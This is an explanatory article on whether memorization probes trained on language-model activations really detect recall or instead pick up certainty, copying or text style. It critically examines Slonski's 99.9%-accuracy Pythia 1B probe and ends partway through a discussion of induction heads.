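# What memorization probes detect in language models, and how to separate memorization from other internal processes

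## What a memorization probe is and what else it could detect

A memorization probe is a small classifier trained on a language model's internal activations to tell whether the model is reproducing or recognising text from its training data. Authors who sue AI companies want to know whether a model has memorized their books, and anyone who relies on a benchmark score wants to know whether the model had already seen the questions. Most tests for memorization use the model's outputs rather than its activations. The reported scores for probes are very high. *Detecting Memorization in Large Language Models* (Slonski, 2024) reports 99.9% accuracy for probes on Pythia 1B, a small open model. Such a score does not settle whether the probe detects memorization, which is harder to establish than it may seem.

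### What a probe reads

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary (32,000 of them in Meta's first Llama models). Given a sequence of tokens, the model assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. Nearly all current models are transformers, which turn each token into a list of numbers and pass the list through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from this list and the lists of earlier tokens, then adds the result back in. The running sum is called the *residual stream*. An *activation*, written h below, is the list of numbers the model computes for one token at one layer. It has hundreds of entries in a small model and many thousands in a large one.

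The *loss* measures how badly a prediction went. If the model gave probability p to the token that came next, the loss on that token is −ln p, in units called nats. A probability of 0.98 gives a loss of 0.02 nats, a probability of 0.5 gives 0.69, and assigning equal probability to each of 32,000 tokens gives 10.4. A loss of zero means the model was fully confident in the right token. *Certainty* is how strongly the model favours its top prediction, whatever the reason and whether or not the prediction is right.

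A linear probe computes a single number from an activation:

score = w·h + b

Here w holds one weight for each entry of h, and b is a constant. To train the probe, a researcher collects activations from texts labeled "memorized" and from *control texts*, which are not memorized. The model stays frozen. A fitting procedure, usually logistic regression, adjusts w and b so that memorized texts score high and control texts score low. The weights w define a direction in the space of activations. The probe measures how far h extends along that direction, and the components of h at right angles to it do not affect the score.

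The researcher then tests the probe on activations that were not used to fit it. Accuracy is the share of examples the probe labels correctly. Balanced accuracy is the average of its accuracy on memorized text and its accuracy on controls, so the probe cannot score well just by favoring the more common class in the test set. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen memorized example scores higher than a randomly chosen control. Random guessing gives an expected score of 0.5 on both balanced accuracy and AUC.

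The fitting procedure uses vectors and labels of 1 and 0. Its only connection to memorization is that someone decides which texts get a 1.

### Exposure, familiarity and recall

"Memorized" can mean at least three things. *Exposure* means the text was in the training data, once or many times. *Familiarity* is an internal signal that the model was trained on the current text, whether or not it can reproduce it. *Recall* is the process of producing the next token of a training text from information stored in the weights.

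Language models usually can't recall the text they were trained on word for word. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2025) examined books from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books that Meta documented as training data for its first Llama models. In the 65-billion-parameter version of Llama 1, passages covering about 25% of the first *Harry Potter* novel each had at least a 1% chance of being reproduced word for word. Such passages covered 0.27% of Richard Kadrey's novel *Sandman Slim*.

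A model can also complete a text verbatim without having trained on an exact copy of it. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch and collected the 50-token sequences that the models completed exactly when given the first half. They deleted every exact copy of those sequences from the training data and trained again. The new models still completed up to 40% of the deleted sequences. The researchers found near-duplicates in the data for every such sequence they looked up. When they used a much harsher filter, which removed any window sharing even five consecutive tokens with a target, the models still completed about 1%, and those tended to be predictable patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) uses the same design on another model, OLMo-2-1B,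 and reports that many of the texts it completed were software licences and other boilerplate, which circulate in many slightly different copies.

Psychologists also separate familiarity from recall, treating recognising an item and reproducing it as different abilities. *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models* (2025) applies human memory tests to language models and finds human-like errors in recognition alongside nearly perfect recall. Rupa and Andy (2026), in *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, provide more direct evidence for training text. They fitted a probe to tell memorized passages from paraphrases in Pythia-70M, then erased the probe's direction from the residual stream at one layer. The probe's advantage over its baseline at that layer fell from 0.643 to 0.161, but recall fell by at most 0.116 nats per token, and the model continued to recite. The model therefore barely needed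 the signal the probe read in order to recite. This is consistent with a familiarity signal, but also with a signal unrelated to memory.

Recall is the easiest of these to test on the model itself. *How much more extraction risk do we find* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard method. A researcher splits a piece of training text into a prefix and a continuation, usually of 50 tokens each, and gives the model the prefix. The model then generates text by *greedy decoding*, which picks the most probable token at every step and so returns the same output every time. The text counts as memorized if the output matches the true continuation exactly.

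An exact match is strong evidence of memorization because the probability of a continuation is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If a model gives each token of a 50-token continuation a probability of 90%, the whole continuation has a probability of 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. For a well-known sentence in *The Great Gatsby* about careless people, Cooper and colleagues measured a probability of over 35% in the 30-billion-parameter Llama 1. That requires an average of nearly 98% per token, which is hard to explain unless the model has stored the sentence in some form.

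The test still produces both false negatives and false positives. Given the same *Gatsby* sentence, the 13-billion-parameter Llama 1 ends its greedy output with an ellipsis where the book has a full stop. The passage therefore fails the exact-match test, although the correct wording had a probability of 14.3%, just behind the greedy version's 14.8%. Researchers therefore also use looser variants, which accept near matches or measure the probability of the continuation directly. Other passages pass the test because they can be guessed without being memorized. *Guess or Recall?* (Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier, 2025) found that a significant proportion of the passages that pass a 32-token version of the test were guessable, meaning that the prefix largely fixed the continuation through repetition or a rigid template. If a probe is trained on labels of this kind, its "memorized" examples will include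 guessable passages.

### The gap in the inference

Suppose the labels are perfect and a probe separates memorized texts from control texts. We can conclude that it detects memorization only if the two sets differ in no other way that leaves a trace in the activations. Braun (2026) points out in *Excess Separability* that a probe trained to separate two sets will use any difference that separates them. A probe has hundreds or thousands of weights, so it can use many such differences.

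A probe may detect differences between the memorized and control texts themselves. Rupa and Andy give an extreme case. One of their memorized passages is the MIT software licence, which begins "Permission is hereby granted", and its control is a paraphrase that begins "Permission is explicitly denied, under all conditions". A probe trained on one such pair distinguished the texts by their tokens and reached an accuracy of 1.000 on every model they tested. Larger collections have the same problem, though it is less obvious. Famous speeches and random web pages, for example, differ in period, subject and style, and a probe could use any of these differences to tell them apart.

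The inference can also fail when the texts match perfectly, because other processes accompany recall inside the model. A model that is reciting is usually almost certain of each next token. Slonski points out that memorized tokens push the loss towards zero and that other mechanisms do the same. These include copying a sentence from earlier in the prompt and finishing a stock phrase. If certainty accompanies recall throughout the probe's training examples, the fitting procedure does not favour a direction for recall over one for certainty. Matching the style more closely doesn't help, because the model is still less sure of the next word in a control speech from the same decade, on the same subject and in the same register, than in a memorized one.

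A probe that detects only the model's certainty can look like a successful memorization probe. Suppose, with invented numbers, that certainty is high on 95% of memorized tokens and 10% of control tokens, and that the probe labels a token "memorized" whenever certainty is high. The probe is then right on 95% of the memorized tokens and 90% of the controls, so its balanced accuracy is (95 + 90) / 2 = 92.5%.

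The same probe can be tested with different controls, using passages the model has never memorized. Each passage appears twice in the prompt, and the test uses tokens from the second appearance. The model can copy these tokens from the first appearance, so its certainty is high on 95% of them too. The probe is still right on 95% of the memorized tokens but now on only 5% of the controls, so its balanced accuracy is (95 + 5) / 2 = 50%.

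For any yes-or-no signal that is present on a share *a* of memorized tokens and a share *b* of controls, a probe that reads it has a balanced accuracy of

1/2 + (a − b)/2

The score depends only on the difference between the two shares, so it reflects the choice of control text as much as the probe. If the probe detected only recall, its score would have stayed the same when the controls changed, as long as copying does not also trigger recall. A probe that detected both recall and certainty, which is probably more realistic, would have lost part of its score.

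### Why control tasks do not close the gap

Older research on probing also addresses memorization, but by the probe rather than the language model. Researchers typically trained a probe to predict from a word's activation whether the word was a noun, a verb or another part of speech. A probe can do well at this without detecting any grammatical information, by identifying the word and repeating the label it had in training. *Measuring Memorization Effect in Word-Level Neural Networks Probing* (2020) measures this effect by comparing the probe's accuracy on words that were in its training data with its accuracy on comparable words that were not. With 50 training sentences, a linear probe on fixed word vectors was 98.5% accurate on the words from training and 74.3% accurate on the others. With 30,000 training sentences and activations that depend on context, the difference disappeared.

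*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposes the best-known remedy. A *control task* gives each word a random label and keeps that label wherever the word occurs. The labels carry no grammatical information, so a probe can only succeed by memorizing the label for each word. *Selectivity* is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. On part-of-speech tagging, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points, so it could have reached its score on the real task largely by memorizing each word's tag. This is one reason linear probes are so common.

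High selectivity shows that a probe found something real in the activations, but not that it found memorization. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, goes further and takes high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the target property. The certainty probe is a counterexample for memorization. It scores 92.5% with its real labels and 50% with random ones, so its selectivity is 42.5 points, yet it detects no memorization. Random labels are unrelated to any property of the text or the model's processing, including recall, certainty, style and subject, so high selectivity doesn't identify which of these the probe detected. In Rupa and Andy's measurements, probes scored close to 0.5 with shuffled labels, but probes trained to separate two sets of paraphrases, neither of them memorized, reached an accuracy of roughly 0.8 in the middle layers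 of Mistral-7B.

A control task can be designed to test one specific alternative explanation. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for probes that predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's chain of reasoning will succeed. States from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could score well using position alone. The paper controls for this by shuffling the real labels only among states at the same position. The real probes still beat these controls, by 0.284 AUC on average in one model and 0.263 in another. This control accounts for position but not for anything that varies among states at the same position. For memorization, Braun similarly asks for a randomized-label task and the strongest classifier that anyone can build from the surface differences between the two sets of text.

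Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object to control tasks on more basic grounds. If a probe can learn a task from the activations, they argue, then the activations contain the information, and there is no further fact about whether the probe "just learned the task". They propose a *control function* instead, which discards part of the activation and keeps, for instance, only the identity of the word. The quantity of interest is the gain:

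G = I(T; R) − I(T; c(R))

T is the label, R is the activation, c(R) is what the control function keeps, and I is mutual information, or how much knowing one quantity reveals about another. Pimentel and colleagues intended the formula for grammar, but it also suits memorization well because the researcher chooses what c(R) keeps. If c(R) keeps certainty, the probe in the example has an estimated gain of zero, since it predicts the label no better than certainty alone does. But to get that result, the researcher must first suspect that the probe is detecting certainty and find a way to measure it.

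## The Pythia 1B probe and the text it misclassifies

Slonski's study appeared in December 2024, and later work uses stricter tests. It is still worth following in detail because Slonski suspected that a memorization probe might detect certainty instead of memorization, tried to prevent this, and published cases where the probe seemed to misclassify text.

Pythia 1B has 16 layers and a residual stream of 2,048 numbers. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) released it in *Pythia* as part of a family of research models, all trained on a corpus called the Pile. They also released tools that reconstruct the exact order of the training data, so researchers can check whether the data included a given passage. Slonski instead judged memorization by the model's confidence.

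### From 100 passages to two million labels

Slonski started with the kinds of text a model is likely to have memorized, such as famous speeches, Bible passages, software licences, nursery rhymes and song lyrics. Slonski tested each passage by hand and kept 100 on which the model's predictions were correct and very confident. Slonski then paired each one with a similar passage that the model had not memorized. For instance, a memorized speech was paired with another speech of similar style and length.

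These labels are weak evidence of whether the model saw a text in training. The study labels Barbara Bush's 1990 commencement address at Wellesley College "not memorized", but the speech is easy to find online and may well have been in the Pile. It differs from the Gettysburg Address, the memorized speech shown beside it, in that the model can't predict it confidently. A stricter label was available from *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models*, in which Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues had already run a 32-token version of the exact-match test on the Pythia models, including Pythia 1B, using sequences from the known training data.

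Slonski then labeled individual tokens by hand, leaving out any part of a famous passage that the model had not memorized. When a word was split into several tokens, Slonski counted only the last token, because finishing a word is a different task from predicting the next word. Each passage contributed at most 100 tokens, so that a long text like the US Constitution could not dominate the dataset. The final dataset had 10,000 tokens, half of them memorized.

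The next step was to find parts of the model that responded differently to the two halves. Each transformer layer contains a *multilayer perceptron* (MLP), which processes each token's activation separately and computes thousands of intermediate values called neurons. Slonski ranked these neurons, along with the other numbers the model computes, by *Cohen's d*:

d = (M₁ − M₂) / SD_pooled

SD_pooled = √[((n₁ − 1)SD₁² + (n₂ − 1)SD₂²) / (n₁ + n₂ − 2)]

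M₁ and M₂ are a neuron's average values on memorized and control tokens, SD₁ and SD₂ are the standard deviations, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of tokens. So d is the distance between the two averages in units of the typical spread within a group. Slonski counted a d of 1 or more as effective separation, which is fairly lenient. If both groups follow bell curves of equal width, a neuron with a d of 1 classifies only 69% of tokens correctly, and 99% accuracy requires a d of about 4.7.

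Many neurons passed the threshold, some by a wide margin. Neuron 6181 in the MLP of layer 10 separated memorized from control tokens with 99% accuracy on its own. Slonski did not use it for the next step because he noticed that some neurons separated the two groups well by responding to certainty in general. To screen these out, Slonski added passages containing repetition, factual retrieval and pattern matching, all labeled "not memorized". A model can predict such text with high certainty, so a neuron that tracks only certainty should mislabel it as memorized. After manual and automated tests, Slonski chose neuron 1857, also in the layer 10 MLP, as the most reliable labeler.

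Slonski then used this neuron to label a much larger body of text, drawn from Cerebras' *SlimPajama-627B*. This is a cleaned and deduplicated collection, a little over half of it from the web archive Common Crawl. It is not the corpus that Pythia was trained on. Slonski ran 200,000 of its documents, about 400 million tokens, through the model and looked for stretches of at least ten tokens on which neuron 1857 stayed on the memorized side of its threshold. Stretches on which it stayed on the other side served as negatives. Slonski trained the final probes on the resulting one million "memorized" tokens and one million "not memorized" tokens.

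### What the 99.9% measures

Slonski trained linear probes and small two-layer networks on these tokens, and they reached 99.9% accuracy on held-out examples. The labels for those examples also came from neuron 1857, so the 99.9% measures how often the probes agree with that neuron. If the neuron responds to a disclaimer that the model never memorized, a probe that does the same is scored as correct.

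High agreement is also easy to achieve here, because the neuron is very nearly a linear probe itself. An MLP neuron starts by computing

u·h′ + c

where h′ is a rescaled copy of the residual stream, u is a list of weights the model learned in training, and c is a constant. A fixed nonlinear function follows. This has the same form as a linear probe's score, w·h + b. In Pythia, the MLP reads the residual stream as it enters the layer, so a probe at that point could come close to reproducing the labels just by setting w to match u. The rule about ten-token stretches makes the task easier still. It throws out passages on which the neuron's value crosses back and forth over the threshold, and these are presumably the hard cases.

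The results from earlier layers are more interesting because a probe there can't simply copy the neuron's weights. Accuracy was already very high by layer 3, but Slonski gives a good reason for caution. The memorized examples came mostly from particular kinds of text, such as books, speeches, licences and disclaimers, while the negatives could come from anything on the web, so a probe could do well by detecting the kind of text.

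To deal with this, Slonski also tested the probe on a curated set in which memorized and non-memorized samples came from the same kinds of source. Accuracy stayed near 100%, which is evidence that the probe does more than tell licences from blog posts. The evidence is weaker than it looks, though, because the paper describes no second collection of matched texts, so the curated set is probably the same 100 pairs that Slonski used to find the neurons. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for*, a guide for authors and reviewers, uses the terms circular analysis and "double dipping" for selecting what to measure and then testing it on the same data. If so, Slonski chose neuron 1857 partly because it separated these pairs, and the probe learned to imitate that neuron, so the probe's success on the pairs is not very surprising.

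New matched pairs would fix the double dipping, but pairs chosen in the same way would still differ in certainty.

### The flagged errors

While labeling the web text, Slonski set aside an odd group of sequences. Neuron 1857 marked them as memorized, but their average loss was above 2 nats, which corresponds to a typical probability of less than 14% for the correct token. A model reciting a text should do much better than that. Slonski read 1,000 of these sequences and sorted them:

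| Type of sequence | Share |
|---|---|
| A few tokens with large losses | 79.2% |
| Calls to action ("Click here to...") | 10.6% |
| Disclaimers ("By clicking next, you agree that we...") | 7.4% |
| Unexplained | 2.8% |

The largest group is mostly templates. A website might describe thousands of businesses in the same words, changing only the name and a few details. Suppose a 20-token sentence has 16 template tokens, each with a probability of 95%, and 4 tokens of name and address, each with a loss of 10. The average loss is about 2.04, even though the model predicts most of the sentence correctly and with high confidence. Slonski counts these sequences as memorized. This is plausible, but confirming it would have required searching the Pile.

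Slonski accepts that the calls to action and disclaimers, 18% of the sample, are genuine errors, and proposes that the model treats such phrases as memorized because they resemble one another so closely. The paper doesn't report how certain the model was on these phrases. If the model gave a high probability to one standard wording and the text used another, the errors suggest that the probe responds to certainty. If the model was unsure, they suggest that the probe responds to the style of boilerplate.

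The neurons that had separated memorized from control text made the same mistakes as the probe, and Slonski concludes that the probes are not at fault. That seems right, but it implies that the labels are at fault, and the 99.9% figure depends on them.

We also can't estimate how often the probe is wrong overall from the 1,000 sequences. Slonski selected them for their high loss, which excluded stock phrases that the model guessed correctly. False positives on such phrases are the most concerning, because guessable text can easily pass even a test of exact reproduction without having been memorized.

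Slonski also checked for missed cases by examining every sequence with an average loss below 1 that neither the memorization probe nor a similar probe for repetition had flagged. All of them involved some other known mechanism. The paper gives no count of these sequences. If there were few, then the two probes together flagged nearly all confidently predicted text, and the memorization probe would be hard to distinguish from one that detects any confident prediction not due to repetition.

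### A label based on loss

To reduce the errors, Slonski trained new probes to predict a graded label instead of a yes or no. Tokens from the "not memorized" set kept a label of 0. Tokens from the "memorized" set got

label = (1 − min(loss, 2)/2)²

The study's memorized speeches had an average loss of 0.15, which gives a label of (1 − 0.075)², or 0.86. A loss of 1 gives a label of 0.25, and a loss of 2 or more gives 0. Losses of 0.15, 1 and 2 correspond to probabilities of 86%, 37% and 14% for the correct token, so the label is a slightly harsher version of that probability.

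As intended, the change lowered the average probe score on the misclassified tokens from 0.91 to 0.27, but only from 0.94 to 0.82 on correctly identified memorized tokens. Some of this difference follows from the definitions, since the sequences counted as misclassified because of their high loss, and the new label penalizes high loss.

The repair probably also ties the probe more closely to the model's certainty. The study treats an activation as the model's basis for predicting the next token. That token isn't part of the input yet, so the activation can't indicate whether the prediction is right. The model's certainty is the most useful information in the activation for estimating the loss. Among the "memorized" tokens, the new label therefore rewards a probe for measuring certainty. The probe still isn't a pure certainty detector, because confident predictions in the "not memorized" set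 are labeled 0.

Slonski regards the graded scores as degrees of memorization. In a fully memorized sequence, the model might give "provide" a probability of nearly 100% after "from the information which you". In a slightly memorized one, it might give "provide" 80% and "supply" 10%. But we'd also expect the second pattern from a model that never memorized the sentence but has learned how legal notices are worded.

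### A neuron that tracks certainty

Slonski also found a strong signal of certainty in the residual stream. One of the stream's 2,048 numbers, "neuron 1668", is unusually large from layer 4 onward, and it tends to be lower when the model's prediction is more certain. At layer 13, its correlation with the probability of the model's top prediction was about −0.7, so a linear relationship accounts for roughly half of the variation. When the value dropped below 40, the top prediction usually had a probability close to 100%.

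Memorized and repeated tokens both had low values on neuron 1668, which separates them from other text. This indicator of certainty also ranked consistently at the top across layers when Slonski scored the dimensions of the residual stream by how well they separated memorized from control tokens.

This matters because the final probes were trained on the residual stream, among other activations, and neuron 1668 was available to them. Slonski's main safeguard was to label repetition and factual retrieval as "not memorized" when choosing neuron 1857. The million negative tokens for the final probes came from web text, and the paper doesn't say how many of them the model predicted confidently. If there were few, a probe could have used neuron 1668 with little loss of accuracy. Slonski doesn't test how well neuron 1668 alone would reproduce the two million labels, which would have shown how much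 of the 99.9% accuracy could be explained by the model's certainty.

It isn't clear what neuron 1668 does. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes neurons in several models, including Pythia 1B, that change how confident a prediction is with little effect on which token ranks first. But those are MLP neurons in the last layer, while 1668 is a position in the residual stream. Neuron 1668 may instead affect how strongly the model favors common words. *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models* (Macocco, Graichen and colleagues, 2025) reports that a few very large numbers in the last layer of Pythia 12B push the model towards common words like "the". If neuron 1668 works this way, a low value would mean a weaker push towards common words, as one might expect when the model has a specific word to predict, but nobody seems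 to have tested this.

### Changing the text before a speech

The prompt tests give the best evidence on what the probe detects. Slonski put different texts in front of memorized and unmemorized speeches and recorded the probe's average score over the first 20 usable tokens of each speech. A score of 0 means "not memorized" and 100 means "memorized".

| Speech | Text placed before it | Layer 0 | Layer 3 | Layer 9 | Layer 15 |
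|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not memorized | Nothing | 53.9 | 32.3 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Not memorized | "Here is a random text" | 56.2 | 33.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Not memorized | "Here is a passage from the Bible" | 85.9 | 65.7 | 8.7 | 2.2 |
| Not memorized | Five memorized speeches | 87.5 | 71.3 | 52.0 | 25.1 |
| Not memorized | Five speeches that were not memorized | 44.8 | 20.4 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Memorized | Nothing | 64.2 | 79.9 | 99.8 | 98.6 |
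| Memorized | Five speeches that were not memorized | 66.5 | 73.5 | 99.8 | 99.5 |
| Memorized | Five versions of the speech rewritten with synonyms | 61.3 | 32.8 | 50.4 | 47.2 |
| Memorized | Five exact copies of the speech | 60.4 | 9.6 | 37.6 | 40.8 |

The sentence about the Bible raises the layer 0 score of a non-memorized speech from 53.9 to 85.9, although the speech is unchanged. This suggests that the probe responds partly to clues about a text's source in the early layers. At layer 3, the same sentence raises the average score from 32.3 to 65.7, crossing the midpoint of the scale. This makes the high accuracy at layer 3 look less impressive, since most memorized text comes from famous sources. The effect is nearly gone by layer 15, so later layers are better for probing.

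Five memorized speeches have a more lasting effect. They raise the score of an unrelated, non-memorized speech from 0.2 to 52.0 at layer 9, yet Slonski reports that the model's predictions remain largely unchanged. Neither recall nor certainty easily explains this result, because the model has no stored text of that speech to recall, and a large change in certainty would have changed the predictions. Perhaps the probe detects something like an expectation that the document contains famous text. The score typically drops to 0 after the first 20 tokens, which is consistent with an expectation that fades as the model processes the speech.

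In another test, Slonski inserted a period between every two words of a memorized text. The model became much worse at predicting the next word, but the probe still classified the text as memorized, with a lower score. In the phrase "tears and blood", the model normally gives "blood" a probability of 100%. When a period came before that word, the model gave "blood" and "sweat" 50% each. With a period only every ten words, the model predicted nearly every word correctly except the one right after each period. The probe's score therefore doesn't depend entirely on successful recall or high certainty. A signal for familiarity or for the style of famous speeches would behave this way too.

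The test with exact copies is the study's strongest evidence that the probe does not detect only certainty. A model that can copy a speech from its prompt should be at least as certain of the next word as one reciting it from memory. A certainty detector would therefore have kept its high score, but the probe's score at layer 15 fell from 98.6 to 40.8. The repetition probe, which Slonski built by the same method, scored 100 from layer 3 onward. The longer prompt did not cause the drop, because five unrelated speeches left the score at 99.5.

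Slonski describes this as a "tug-of-war" in which the model prefers to copy when it can, and copying weakens memorization. There is a simpler explanation. Slonski had labeled repeated passages "not memorized" when choosing neuron 1857, so a low score on repeated text is what the selection aimed for. Suppose a probe computes

score = certainty − copying

with each term equal to 0 or 1. An ordinary control speech scores 0 − 0 = 0, a memorized speech scores 1 − 0 = 1, and a speech that the model copies from its prompt scores 1 − 1 = 0. This is roughly the observed pattern, and the formula has no term for recall. Whether the model was still retrieving the speech from its weights while copying it is left open, as Slonski partly acknowledges.

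The synonym test is better evidence for competition, because the model's behavior changes too. With five rewritten versions in the prompt, the average loss on the original speech rises from 0.15 to 0.92. The model could recite the speech before, but now it gives much lower probabilities to the right words, presumably because it gives some probability to the synonyms from the prompt. At layer 15, the memorization probe reads 47.2 and the repetition probe reads 44.6.

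Ruling out the formula above would require text that the model predicts with certainty but neither copies nor has memorized, such as a counting sequence or a sentence that ends in a well-known fact. Slonski included such text when choosing neuron 1857, which is a strength of the study, but reports no probe scores for it. The closest published cases are the calls to action and disclaimers, which the probe misclassified.

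### Suppressing memorization

If the probe has found something the model uses to recite, then interfering with it should stop the recitation. Slonski tested this by changing the activations while the model was running:

h_new = h − α(h·ŵ)²ŵ

Here ŵ is the probe's weight vector scaled to length 1, h·ŵ measures how far the activation extends in the probe direction, and α sets the strength of the subtraction. Squaring h·ŵ concentrates the effect on tokens where it is large. With α at 0.05, an activation that extends 10 units along the probe direction loses 5 of them, while one that extends 1 unit loses 0.05.

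Memorization appeared to be spread over many layers, so Slonski intervened at many places in the model. Slonski set the strengths of these interventions with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies candidate settings and selects among them. The search was meant to raise the loss on memorized text to the level of non-memorized text without changing the loss on non-memorized text, and it did both. For example, the model normally predicts the word "nation" with near certainty in the line from Martin Luther King's "I Have a Dream" speech about his children one day living in a nation that doesn't judge them by skin color. After the intervention, its top predictions were "house" (22%), "place" (11%) and "world" (6%).

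The same method worked less well on repetition. It raised the loss on repeated text from nearly zero to about 3, but it also raised the loss on text labeled as not repeated. Slonski attributes this to the names and common expressions that recur in most ordinary text.

Slonski takes the results as evidence that the probes found a cause of recitation and not just a trace of it, because the intervention changed what the model did. Rupa and Andy got a different result in Pythia-70M, where erasing a probe direction at one layer barely affected recitation. The two experiments differ a lot, though, because Slonski intervened at many points and chose strengths specifically to disrupt memorized text. Slonski also doesn't say whether the passages used for the final comparison were separate from those used to choose the strengths.

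The prediction of "house" suggests that the intervention affected more than confidence. If it had only lowered the model's confidence, "nation" should have stayed the top prediction with a lower probability. The paper's claim that other mechanisms remained intact is harder to assess, because its comparison uses ordinary non-memorized speeches and similar text, where the model's confidence is already low and can't fall much further. Slonski doesn't report how suppressing memorization affects predictions on repeated passages, stock phrases or simple facts. If it made those predictions worse, the probe direction would not be specific to memorization.

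Slonski writes in the limitations section that the mechanisms behind the probes "might encompass more than just memorization or repetition" and that separating them needs further research. Slonski also found that more than half of the numbers in the layer 11 output differ clearly between repeated and other text, and thinks it unlikely that the model uses so much of its activation for repetition alone.

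In a later, stricter test of Pythia 1B, Rupa and Andy trained probes on some memorized passages and tested them on others, then subtracted the accuracy for two sets of non-memorized paraphrases. The difference averaged 0.274 across the layers, 5.1 standard deviations above the result with shuffled labels. Some signal in Pythia 1B therefore carries over from one memorized passage to another, but it is much weaker than an accuracy of 99.9% would suggest.

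## Internal processes that occur together with recall

The processes most easily confused with recall are the model's certainty, copying from the prompt, completing stock phrases, and looking up facts and familiar names. A researcher can distinguish one of these from recall by finding text where only one of the two occurs and checking which one the probe's score follows. Choosing such text requires some knowledge of how each process works.

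### Certainty

A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score called a *logit*. It then converts the logits to probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of the results. Three tokens with logits of 4, 2 and 1 get probabilities of 84%, 11% and 4%. If something halves all three logits, the top token stays the same, but its probability falls to 63% and the other two rise to 23% and 14%.

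Stolfo and colleagues worked out how a small group of neurons in the last MLP does this. Researchers call them *entropy neurons*, because entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are. They act through *LayerNorm*, a step that rescales the residual stream x just before the model computes the logits:

logits = W · (x − mean(x)) / √(Var(x) + ε)

Here mean(x) and Var(x) are the mean and variance of the numbers in x, ε is a tiny constant, and W is a matrix of learned weights. In GPT-2 Small, x has 768 numbers, and about a dozen directions in that space have almost no effect on the logits. Entropy neurons write almost entirely to those directions. Their output doesn't raise any token's logit relative to the others, but it increases the variance of x, so the division shrinks every logit, halving them if the square root doubles.

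To check this, the researchers replaced a neuron's activation with its average and measured how much the loss changed. They then repeated the test while holding the square root at its original value. For 100 randomly chosen neurons, the two results barely differed. For six entropy neurons, the loss changed much less when the square root was held fixed, in some cases by only a small fraction of the original change.

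Entropy neurons seem to hedge against confident mistakes. In one web text, GPT-2 Small confidently but wrongly predicted "otherapy" after "Mes", and an entropy neuron activated and limited the loss. The same neuron slightly increases the loss when the model is right.

*Token-frequency neurons* change certainty in a different way, by raising or lowering each logit in proportion to the logarithm of the token's frequency. This can also change which token ranks first. When a model has little information to go on, its predictions move towards the overall frequencies of tokens, with words like "the" near the top. One token-frequency neuron in Pythia 410M lowers certainty by suppressing common tokens rather than promoting them. Stolfo and colleagues explain that the model predicts common tokens even more often than their frequency warrants, so suppressing them brings its predictions closer to the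 true frequencies.

Recent work mostly supports the account of entropy neurons. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) describes versions of GPT-2 without LayerNorm. In GPT-2 Medium, the entropy neurons no longer had an effect, and the altered models were overconfident, as the mechanism predicts. However, the neurons had also weakened somewhat in a comparison model that kept LayerNorm but had similar extra training.

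Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025), in *Context Copying Modulation*, found entropy neurons in newer models, including Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, but had to change the method for identifying them. Earlier researchers looked for unusually large output weights, whereas entropy neurons in Llama-3-8B have smaller output weights than other neurons. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) reports largely the same entropy neurons in base models and in versions with further training, and concludes that they can't explain why the two differ in confidence. However, it considered only the quarter of neurons with the largest weights, so it may have missed some entropy neurons.

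Entropy neurons also complicate an obvious control for certainty, which is to choose control text that the model predicts with the same probabilities as the memorized text. Two passages can have equal probabilities even if entropy neurons lowered the model's confidence on only one of them. A probe on the final residual stream can read this difference, which would lie in directions that barely affect the logits directly. A probe on an earlier layer can't read these neurons because the model computes them later, but it may read whatever activates them.

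A model can be nearly certain of the next number in a list that counts up from an arbitrary number, such as 48,213, without having stored the list. Recall should also sometimes occur with low certainty. The Lord's Prayer exists in versions with "forgive us our debts", "trespasses" and "sins", and a model that has memorized several versions should split its probability among those words.

### Copying from the prompt

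Each transformer layer contains *attention heads*, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. A head computes a *query* for the current token, and a *key* and a *value* for that token and each earlier one. The better a token's key matches the query, the more of its value the head adds to the current activation.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, describe how two heads in different layers can work together to continue a repeated sequence. Suppose the prompt is "A B C A", where each letter stands for any token:

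1. In an earlier layer, a *previous-token head* adds a record of A to the activation of B. That activation now contains the information that A came just before.
2. In a later layer, an *induction head* computes a query at the second A. The query matches the keys of tokens that came after an A, so it matches B.
3. The induction head adds B's value to the activation of the second A, which raises the logit of B.

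The model therefore predicts B. If B does come next, the same steps lead to C. *What Survives the Reset* (2026) traces this circuit and notes that no part of it depends on what the tokens mean. The circuit works on random tokens, which no model could have memorized, and researchers use these to find induction heads. The paper gives a model 16 sequences of 128 random tokens, with each sequence repeated once. A head counts as an induction head if, during the repeat, it puts on average more than 0.3 of its attention on the token that followed the current token the first time.

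Olsson and colleagues had strong causal evidence only for small models. Later experiments tested larger models by switching off their induction heads. In *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning*, Doan, Hiraoka and Inui (2025) showed Llama-3.1-8B ten labeled strings, some with a pattern, like "XHXH", and some without, like "ZEWF", then asked it to label new ones. Switching off one of the model's 1,024 heads made little difference. Switching off three or more induction heads lowered the share of patterned strings it labeled correctly by about 75 percentage points. Some of this drop may be due to general damage, because the model also began to produce broken output.

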